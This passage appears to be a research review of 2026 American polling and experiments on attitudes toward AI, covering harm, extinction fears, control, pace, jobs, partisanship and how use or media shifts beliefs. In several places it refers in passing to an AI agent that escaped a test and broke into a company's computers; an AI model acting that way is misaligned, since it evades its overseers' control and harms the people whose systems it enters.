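The first two figures for daily life come from the trend tables of Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and the third comes from the pollster's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 11-point rise is far larger than chance would usually produce. Part of it came from people forming an opinion, since the share who gave no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Among those who gave one, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62% by March and was 61% in September.

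The rise in Gallup's series was a return to an earlier level. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in May 2026, compared with 40% in 2023. Responses to YouGov's extinction question followed much the same path, which gives more confidence in the pattern because Gallup, unlike YouGov, recruits its panel at random. Young adults are an exception, as the share of people aged 18 to 29 who saw more harm was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

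Quinnipiac's results give no sign that the incidents and warnings made Americans more negative, since the share expecting more harm was 2 points lower in September than in March. But the question was about daily life, and someone who learned that an AI agent had hacked a company might worry more about humanity's future without expecting AI to do them more harm at work or at home.

Annenberg's question about the country as a whole is broader, and most of the same people answered it both times. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), the share expecting a negative impact fell by 2.4 points between the two waves, a change that could be due to chance. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both, individual answers fell by 1.4 points on average, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Americans' expectations therefore probably did not become much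 worse between March and July, a period that includes the Erdős result. The escape may have happened before these interviews ended, but the September warnings came well after them.

Reuters and Ipsos asked more often. In their September poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since they first asked in March. A 3-point change between polls of this size could easily be chance, so the new high is weak evidence that September's events changed opinion.

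### How many people fear the end of humanity?

Three polls in September and October asked about the most extreme danger, and their headline figures range from 33% to 73%.

| Poll | Question | Strong answers | Milder answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant" | 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned | 35% somewhat concerned |
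| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk | – |

The Politico figures come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the ABC ones from WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The polls agree better than their headlines do. In each of them, between 33% and 38% of Americans chose a strongly worded answer. Politico and Quinnipiac reached their much higher totals by adding a milder answer. (Politico's total is 63%, which news reports rounded up to "about two-thirds".)

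These results are weak evidence of a jump in fear. In April, 45% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race, and in September 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. But Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten" survival, and something can threaten humanity without ending it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, also notes that Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers, so the two polls reached people in different ways. In the Yahoo poll of October 2025, before any of the events in the table, a majority (53%) already thought AI would probably destroy humanity.

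YouGov's own series offers the best chance of detecting a real rise. By about September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If moderates fell in between, the total was probably around 50%, a few points above April's 45%. A rise of that size would be near the limit of what chance could produce, and the estimate is rough, so it isn't enough to tell whether the summer made Americans more afraid of extinction.

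### Control and pace

The incidents bear most directly on whether people can control AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

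Neither poll can show that the incidents caused this worry, which was already growing before them. In YouGov's surveys, the share of people very concerned about AI reducing human oversight rose by 10 points in the year to April 2026. People also mean several things by control. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. This is an objection to people handing decisions to AI, and it would make sense even if no agent had ever escaped from a test.

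Even after the disclosures, more Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). That order is reasonable, because criminals were using AI long before agents broke out of tests. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, a larger share than for any other danger ABC reported and more than twice the share for extinction. Hacking was also the one danger of which the incidents had given a direct example. But Americans have been hearing about hackers for decades, and without an earlier poll that asked the same question, nobody can tell how much the incidents added to their concern.

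Opinion on the pace of AI development looks almost unchanged over the year. In February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The share was 71% in a YouGov poll in early May and 64% in an AP-NORC poll in late September.

The match between February and September is partly luck. Pew's February poll let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's September poll chose one of the three speeds. Among people with an opinion, Pew's figure rises from 63% to 75%, 11 points above September's. Neither comparison is quite fair, because some of those who were unsure would have picked "too fast" if they had been made to choose. The polls show only that a large majority thought AI was moving too fast both before and after the incidents.

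People's answers about how fast companies should develop AI depend heavily on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was good enough and companies should pause development, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered more choices, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many of Politico's 48% might have preferred a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

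### A September dip?

If the September warnings changed opinion, the effect may have been brief. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 42% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 51% unfavorably in September, compared with 46% and 45% in early October. If each sample had about 1,000 people, the 6-point fall in the unfavorable share would be larger than sampling error usually produces.

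Two groups account for an unusual amount of the movement. Among Republicans, the favorable share minus the unfavorable share was +17 points in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. Among men aged 55 and over, it was +10, −10 and +12. Both groups ended within two points of where they started. A few weeks of frightening news that people then forgot would produce this pattern, but so would a September sample that happened to include unusually gloomy older Republicans. The two groups overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

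Reassurance from President Trump is another possible reason for the recovery. In September he hosted a summit with technology executives, argued that AI companies should regulate themselves and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". But 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about this, so it can't have reassured many of them directly. (The new name may cause trouble for pollsters. Someone who has heard the government call today's chatbots super intelligence could easily misunderstand a question about whether superintelligence will ever exist.)

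The first large poll after the October 6 proofs found more negative views of AI than Navigator had. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13, and 57% said AI was bad for society, while 42% said it was good. The difference isn't evidence that the proofs made opinion more negative, because "good for society" and "favorable" are different questions, and the same respondents split almost evenly, 50% to 49%, on whether AI was good or bad for them personally. Roser notes that only 9% chose the positive answer in Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which offered a middle option.

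### Jobs, data centers and the midterms

Fear of job losses is the best candidate explanation for the rise before the summer. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points and the share expecting more harm rose by 11 over the same eleven months. In Gallup's survey, young adults' views changed most on both jobs and harm, and the share of them who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. In a mid-May poll by CBS News (2026), most younger and most older Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

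But people may also expect AI to destroy jobs because they already dislike it. Polls differ on whether workers have become more worried about their own jobs. The share concerned that AI might make their job obsolete rose from 21% to 30% in Quinnipiac's polls, while a similar worry in YouGov's surveys barely changed over much of the same period. Worry about job losses could still explain why people see AI as harmful to the country, since someone can feel safe in their own job and worry about their children's.

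Jobs are harder to connect with fear of extinction, though people do mention the two together. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned *Terminator*, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A pollster who asked him whether he was concerned about AI would record both fears as one answer.

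In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61% over about four months in 2026. The rise was about the same among people who answered twice, so a change in the sample can't explain it. Opposition rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats.

The rise in opposition to data centers is one of the clearest changes in opinion in the 2026 polls, but the same respondents' expectations about AI's effect on the country stayed flat. So at least until July, anger about data centers doesn't seem to have spread to AI in general, and more negative views of AI can't be why opposition grew. Local problems such as noise are a simpler explanation. Annenberg's result also shows that a survey of this size can detect a large shift within a few months, which makes its flat result on AI's overall impact more convincing.

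The midterm campaign may have changed which people worry about AI more than it changed how many do. In late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the shares were 76% and 54%. The gap had grown from 5 points to 22, though differences in the two pollsters' methods could explain some of the increase. Also that autumn, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, and in the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

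Trump had called warnings about AI a hoax and opposed slowing its development, so many voters could take their view of the danger from their view of him. Changes in answers to the extinction question support this. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. Since then the liberal share has risen by 19 points and the conservative share has hardly moved. People with different beliefs can reasonably react differently to the same evidence, but these groups started with similar levels of concern, so either they heard different news or they trusted different people to interpret it.

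That split may be older than the campaign. YouGov's overall figure for extinction concern rose in spring 2025, a few months after Trump returned to office and more than a year before the midterms. The size of the split also varied by question. In the Politico poll, 60% of 2024 Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters.

### Why the warnings traveled further than the proofs

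In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, though most of them probably knew only the outline. About two weeks later, 83% told Navigator they were unfamiliar with Amodei, whose essay was at the center of the story. If both polls describe the same public, at least half of Americans had followed the news without recognizing his name. People can hear that the companies themselves are worried without knowing who said what, and that may be the part of the story most likely to change their minds. In the Politico poll, about half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

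None of these polls included a question about whether people had heard of the mathematical results. Annenberg asked how much people had heard, read or seen about AI in general, which is only weak evidence. The share who answered at least a moderate amount was 78% in February and March and 76% in June and July, so the Erdős result doesn't seem to have drawn many new people into following AI. The October release was much bigger and may have reached more new people.

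Specialists took the mathematics seriously. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the AI proof invents a completely new construction. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, and about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before the October 6 release. Their answers partly reflect worries about the job market, but the respondents could judge what AI had done.

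Most of the public has to take such judgments on trust. Anyone can judge a generated picture or understand that an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a company's computers, but few people can tell whether the Unique Games Conjecture is much harder than the homework problems chatbots had been doing for years. People who already thought computers were good at mathematics might not be surprised that a machine can prove theorems.

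The proofs and the incidents are also evidence about different things. Solving a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades is strong evidence that AI can do original intellectual work, because nobody had written an answer for it to copy. People who thought machines could only rearrange what humans had already done should therefore expect superhuman AI sooner. But a proof alone shows little about whether AI will obey instructions. An agent that leaves a test and hacks another company is evidence about whether people can control AI, and it would be worrying even if the agent were no cleverer than an ordinary human hacker.

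The autumn polls mostly covered harm, control and pace, the subjects on which the incidents should have changed minds. They did not cover the questions that the proofs bear on, such as whether and when AI will become more intelligent than people. YouGov's latest figures on those questions are from April, a month before the Erdős result. Even if the public's timelines had shortened by ten years in October, these polls would not have detected it.

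Pollsters started asking about AI's mathematical ability in November. On November 21, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked whether AI would be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture more than six weeks earlier, so the question was worded as a prediction about something that had arguably already happened. A well-informed person could still answer no because human mathematicians might have found these proofs eventually, but most people who answered no probably hadn't heard the news.

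## What people conclude from using AI themselves

By spring 2026, most Americans had some first-hand evidence of what AI can do. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 21% used AI tools at least daily, 42% used them less often and 31% never did. Using AI tends to give people firmer opinions about it, and in one experiment it made them less worried. But their experience is a poor guide to what AI can do on tasks they haven't tried, because people tend to judge AI as they would judge a person.

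Of the studies that isolate first-hand use, only a British experiment randomly assigned who used AI. In a Danish study and an American panel, people chose for themselves, so the results may partly reflect existing differences between those who chose to use AI and those who didn't.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had 1,041 working-age adults in the UK do three office tasks in July 2023. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were and answered questions about a complicated document. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The whole survey took about 28 minutes.

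The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It was 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. With groups this size and opinion evenly split, a difference has to be about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance, so the smallest of these effects are borderline.

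Using ChatGPT didn't make people more afraid for their jobs on average, but it made them more supportive of government-funded training, and they placed themselves further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users expected to benefit themselves but worried about other workers. Question order may partly explain the political shift, since people who had just endorsed several left-wing policies might have wanted to sound consistent.

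The drop in perceived threat is the result most relevant to beliefs about superhuman AI, and it is hard to justify from what participants saw. Using a chatbot to improve an email gives people evidence that it is useful, but very little evidence about whether humans could control a far more capable system. Participants may have let a pleasant experience affect their answers to unrelated questions. The control group had also just done the same chores by hand, which might have put some of them in a worse mood.

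Participants answered the questions straight after the tasks, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. They all already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them. Haslberger and colleagues think complete beginners would have reacted more strongly. That is plausible, but people who had avoided signing up may have been harder to impress.

### People who tried it by choice

Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues asked 5,899 Danes in spring 2022, and again in 2024, whether AI's benefits in health care outweighed its risks (*Changes in public perception of AI in healthcare after exposure to ChatGPT*, 2025). The participants' average age was 65, and about half had diabetes. By 2024, 20% had used ChatGPT, though few used it often.

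People who were unsure in 2022 were more likely to have made up their minds by 2024 if they had tried ChatGPT. Among this group, 29% of users had come to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of non-users. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, the odds of moving to "benefits" instead of staying unsure were 3.21 times as high for users, although the raw share who moved was only about twice as high. Users were also more likely to come to see mainly risks (12%, compared with 7% of non-users).

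Overall, users became less positive. The share who saw mainly benefits fell by 5.8 points among both users (from 61.5% to 55.7%) and non-users (from 35.1% to 29.3%). Isaksen and colleagues describe the negative trend as less pronounced among users. The share who saw mainly benefits did fall proportionally less among users, but the share who saw mainly risks rose slightly more among users than among non-users.

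In 2024, users were 26 points more likely than non-users to see mainly benefits, but the gap was already that large in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A pollster with only the 2024 survey might have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT had persuaded them.

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen, Germany, ran the American panel, "Evolution of AI perceptions", surveying people on Prolific six times between September 2024 and July 2025. The final questionnaire, *AI Trends_Wave6*, excluded anyone who neither used AI nor was open to using it. Henestrosa (2025) reports in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* that the sample shrank from 1,007 to 514 people, while the share using AI rose from 76% to 89%. Some people probably took up AI during the study, but non-users may also have been more likely to drop out.

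In *From Tools to Companions?*, participants increasingly saw chatbots as tools, even as the chatbots became more humanlike. Luther and Sarigül had expected participants to see them increasingly as social actors. Participants' intention to use AI started high and declined, with a slight upturn. Those who saw AI as a social actor rated it as more intelligent, but this link didn't grow stronger over time.

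Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or social actor?*, used four waves of the panel to study how credible people found AI. At any one time, how credible people found AI was related to how intelligent it seemed to them. But Klein and Utz found no evidence that a change in how a person saw AI affected how credible that person later found it. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, listed several analyses as still in progress in early 2026. One of them, described by Ehrhardt in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, tests whether bad experiences reduce trust more than good ones increase it.

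The panel gives no sign that regular use makes people feel they are dealing with another mind. It can't show that use caused the change, because it has no comparison group and everyone lived through the same ten months of AI news. Calling AI a tool also doesn't imply a low opinion of its abilities, since a chess program is a tool that beats every human player.

### From one answer to the next

Users can't try an AI model on everything, so they have to guess how it will do on other questions from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these guesses the human generalization function. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972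 examples from questions in 79 benchmark tasks.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Wrong answers tended to change estimates more often than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict people's reactions, and it predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty mattered too. For example, the model predicted that a right answer to a basic question about color would do little to change expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer would be more likely to change them.

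This is a sensible way to judge a person. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong students get 98% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones right, and weak students get 70% and 20%. Before seeing any answers, a teacher should give the student a 50% chance of getting a hard question right. If the student then gets an easy question wrong, the chance that they are strong falls from 50% to about 6% by Bayes' rule, because strong students almost never miss easy questions. The student's chance of getting a hard question right falls to 24%.

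The same reasoning can fail badly for AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems in August 2023. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its errors were almost unrelated to how hard people found the problems. It failed about a fifth of the easy problems and about the same share of the hard ones.

| What the observer has seen | Student's chance on another hard question | ChatGPT 3.5's approximate success rate on hard problems |
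|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| An error on a hard question | 32% | 80% |
| An error on an easy question | 24% | 80% |

Someone who doesn't know how good an AI model is should lose some trust after any error, but it is a mistake to lose more trust because the question was easy. Judging the model by a question's difficulty can also produce too much trust. Seeing the student solve a hard problem should raise the teacher's estimate of the student's chance of solving an easy one from 84% to 92%, but ChatGPT 3.5 would still have failed about one easy problem in five.

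In an experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people judge how hard a problem is for AI partly by how hard it is for humans. The harder a problem was for people, the less participants expected ChatGPT to solve it, but these expectations fell only about half as steeply as their expectations of a human. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed easier problems and gained more when it solved harder ones.

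Experience didn't fully correct the habit. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best strategy was to give the AI only the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% when it was a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

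People also react to how strange an error looks. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real answers from a parenting chatbot that had misunderstood the question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one doesn't help, and neither does advice on the best brand of baby food, but no sensible person would make the second mistake. Among parents who saw the stranger errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw more reasonable errors. Yet most of the chatbot's answers were highly useful.

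Other research suggests that people expect AI to be more uniform than it is. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI that was good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson report in the conference program *EASP's Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026) that participants across six studies expected an AI's performance to vary less than a person's, so the same improvement or decline changed their opinion of an AI more than their opinion of a person.

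These habits could distort beliefs about superhuman AI in either direction. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry" may conclude that it could never do original mathematics, which would be a fair conclusion about a person. Someone who hears that AI has proved a famous conjecture may assume that it can also run a company. More capable models can make overconfidence worse. Of the eight models Vafa and colleagues tested, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when mistakes mattered little, but was worst by a small margin when users needed to be 99% sure of an answer.

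However, how hard a task is for people is sometimes a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR can calculate time horizons only because software tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for AI models. Dreyfuss and Raux chose a subject in which difficulty for people and difficulty for AI were unrelated, and they tested a model that is now very old. Their results are better evidence of how people reason about AI than of how often that reasoning fails today.

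### Believed and measured ability

Americans are split on whether AI thinks better than the average person. In YouGov's July 2026 poll, the share who said it does was only 4 points larger than the share who said it thinks worse. The gap was 40 points when the comparison was with an elementary school student and 27 points with a high school student, but only 2 points with the average computer programmer and 1 point with the average college professor. More people also rated AI above themselves than below. Americans seem to hardly distinguish between an average adult and a professor when comparing them with AI.

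Americans who used AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans on factual knowledge, complex reasoning and creativity than those who rarely or never used it. *Humans Increasingly Like LLMs but Trust Is Another Matter* reports an Elon University poll of 500 people in which half thought the models were smarter. Using AI may have raised people's opinion of it, but the Danish study shows that people who take up AI can already view it more favorably before they start.

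Gallup found that in 2026 Americans still rated AI below people on every task the poll had also covered in 2023. The share who thought AI was worse than people fell by 7 points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Opinions of AI's hiring recommendations hardly changed.

Test results are available for work similar to some of the tasks in these polls, and they suggest that the public underrates AI most where answers are easy to check:

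- **Schoolwork.** Only 29% of Americans told Gallup that AI is better than people at helping students with homework or studying, up from 26% in 2023. Yet in August 2023 ChatGPT 3.5 already beat the average adult by 15 points on school mathematics. Respondents may have been thinking of a good teacher, though, and solving a problem is different from explaining it to a bored twelve-year-old.
- **Programming.** The best models can handle some week-long software tasks but fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, so an even split between AI and the average programmer is defensible.
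- **Complex reasoning.** Americans put AI only slightly ahead of people in July, two months after it had disproved Erdős's conjecture. Rating it below people is hard to reconcile with that result, unless respondents had in mind something like settling a family dispute.

The changes in Gallup's survey pass the direction test, because AI has improved at both driving and giving advice. The size test is harder to apply, because Gallup's respondents compared AI with "people", who include both careless and professional drivers.

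### Out-of-date impressions

Some people may underrate AI because they last tried it long ago. In YouGov's usage survey, 46% of Americans never used AI tools or used them less than once a month. Someone who gave up on chatbots after trying Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 would have used a model that scores 44 points below the current record on Epoch's index.

Free versions can have the same effect. In July 2023, free ChatGPT accounts ran on GPT-3.5, while paying subscribers could use GPT-4, so many people in the British experiment probably saw the weaker model. Surveys that measure only how often people use AI miss this difference. In the Tübingen questionnaire, people named their favorite AI system, but the list included Siri and Alexa alongside ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who used AI to write software and someone who used it to set a kitchen timer could both report using it every day.

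People with the latest models may still miss much of the improvement, depending on what they use them for. In YouGov's survey, the most common use was looking up the answer to a question, at 60%, while only 11% had used AI to help with coding. Chatbots could already answer many simple questions in 2023, so someone who asks nothing harder has little chance to notice how much better they have become at difficult work.

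But heavy use doesn't guarantee an accurate picture either. The forum post *The bias still making some experts underestimate LLMs* argues that experienced users dwell on the small flaws that remain and lose sight of how much the models have improved. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks. If both are right, people could overrate AI on simple tasks and still underrate what it could do with harder problems.

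Researchers could fairly easily find out how much outdated impressions matter. They could give a random half of a panel a month's access to the best available model, have them try it on difficult work from their own jobs, and ask everyone before and after when they think AI might surpass people. The British experiment showed that random assignment is practical, but it didn't include that question.

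## Experiments with arguments, forecasts and media

In the British experiment, half an hour with ChatGPT made people less likely to call AI a serious threat. But people who read or hear that AI could be catastrophic usually report more fear immediately afterwards, though seldom much more. Researchers have rarely checked whether such effects last. One team that checked about two months later found no remaining effect.

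### Asking the same people twice

The simplest design is to ask people for their view, show them something and ask again. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival, ran ten such surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants from Prolific, who read a news article or watched a video about the danger from AI. Across all 500 people, the mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the events they thought most likely to end humanity, and between 26% and 64% of them, depending on the article or video, moved AI up their list or added it. Videos had larger effects than articles, but the items also differed in length and in who was speaking, so format may not explain the difference.

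The second example is a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky about superhuman AI. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. They estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

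The jump in the median exaggerates the change. Attendees chose from seven bands, and Kestin and Soares coded each band at its midpoint, so the median could only stay the same or jump to another midpoint. Of the 89 attendees, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one the second time and 6 gave a lower one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, about the same rise as in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys.

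The audience was also self-selected and probably not typical. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 poll of American voters. People who choose to hear an argument may be unusually open to it, so the change measured in this audience may not apply to the wider public.

Neither study had a control group of similar people who answered the same questions without seeing the message. This matters less than it does for polls taken a year apart, because little else happens in the world during an hour-long talk. The more serious problem is that people may change their answers without changing their minds.

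### Demand effects

A demand effect occurs when respondents give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who estimates the chance of extinction, watches a video about extinction and then answers the same question again can easily guess the study's purpose. At Harvard, the speaker was also one of the researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure, which anonymous answers reduce but can't remove.

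Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move upwards as they would be if rises and falls were equally common. That makes chance a very poor explanation, but an audience that reported rises out of politeness would have produced the same number.

Asking people whether they have changed their minds is even riskier. In a pilot study by Wilson, who advocates spreading information about AI risk, 52% of people said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Nobody can check these answers without a separate measure of their earlier concern.

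Reading about possible problems with AI does not always make people more concerned. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes a study in which 403 Americans read about 16 such problems in October 2025, from deepfakes to superintelligence. They rated their general concern about AI before and after, and it did not rise, although any wish to please the researchers should have raised it. Many participants were already worried, which left less room for a rise, and some of the problems may have struck them as silly. They ranked superintelligence 13th of the 16.

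### Randomly chosen comparison groups

Random assignment avoids most of the problems with asking people twice, because each person can be asked only once and has no earlier answer to revise. Demand effects can remain, since people who have just read five frightening headlines may still guess what the researchers expect.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that used this design in 2024, on 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Critics of extinction warnings often argue that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi showed people five headlines, with opening lines, about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

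Extinction headlines made participants see AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the effect was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was 0.31 points and no longer significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The effect in that experiment was about 6% of the five-point scale's range (four points) but only 3% of the ten-point scale's (nine points).

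The evidence for distraction was weak. In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Participants also rated present harms as more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had seen. These results count against the idea that extinction warnings make people care less about other harms. They are weaker evidence about competition for attention, because a parliament has time for only a few dangers even if people rate all of them as serious.

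Experts seem harder to move. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read either a warning by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. This was a stricter comparison because the control group also read about AI. The warnings produced only small, inconclusive shifts.

### Wording and content

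Describing AI in human terms made little difference to readers' views in an experiment on 815 Americans, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Four groups read articles about language models or recommendation systems, in humanlike or neutral wording. The wording had little effect on their views on any topic, including jobs, safety testing and losing control of AI. Many critics worry that humanlike wording, such as writing that a model "thinks", misleads the public.

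A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. They became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. The result for fear of losing control was inconclusive, although one would expect such articles to affect that belief most.

The result on safety testing is also less reliable than it looks. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. If the second set invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. Comparing this group with the other four would have exposed the problem, but Hou and colleagues compared it only with its own earlier answers. The result on society is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

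Videos that gave different accounts of what AI is had more effect than changes in wording. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. One video explained that language models predict the next word, another presented them as tools, and the third suggested that they could be companions, able to connect with people. Participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

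On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 2.76 among people who saw the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. Both are well below the midpoint, so viewers of the companion video still thought language models mostly lack these capacities. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later in a new group of 604 people. That makes the finding more reliable but doesn't show that the effect lasts, because nobody from the first group took part.

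The second experiment also tested behaviour by having participants answer factual questions with help from a fictional AI system, whose answers were sometimes wrong or inconsistent. The videos didn't change how much participants relied on the system overall, though those who had learned about next-word prediction relied on it less when its answers were inconsistent.

### Near dates and distant dates

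In a March 2024 experiment by the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Anil Menon, forecasts of earlier job losses from AI did not generally make people more worried about job loss than forecasts of later ones. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no forecast. Taken together, the three forecasts raised worry, but they didn't change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or retraining.

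UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself. This doesn't show that the distant date worked better than the near ones. If the four groups were equal in size, the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be up to about 5.6 points. A 6-point effect for 2060 would then be significant and a 5-point effect for 2026 would not, though the two are nearly equal.

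If the difference is real, credibility is probably the reason, as Menon and Zhang suggest. Suppose a reader's worry would be 10 out of 10 if they believed the 2026 forecast, 8 if they believed the 2060 one and 3 if they believed neither. If they give the 2060 forecast a 50% chance of being right, their average worry is 5.5. If they give the 2026 forecast a 10% chance, their average worry is 3.7, even though that forecast would frighten them more if they believed it. An implausible date may also make people doubt the rest of the message.

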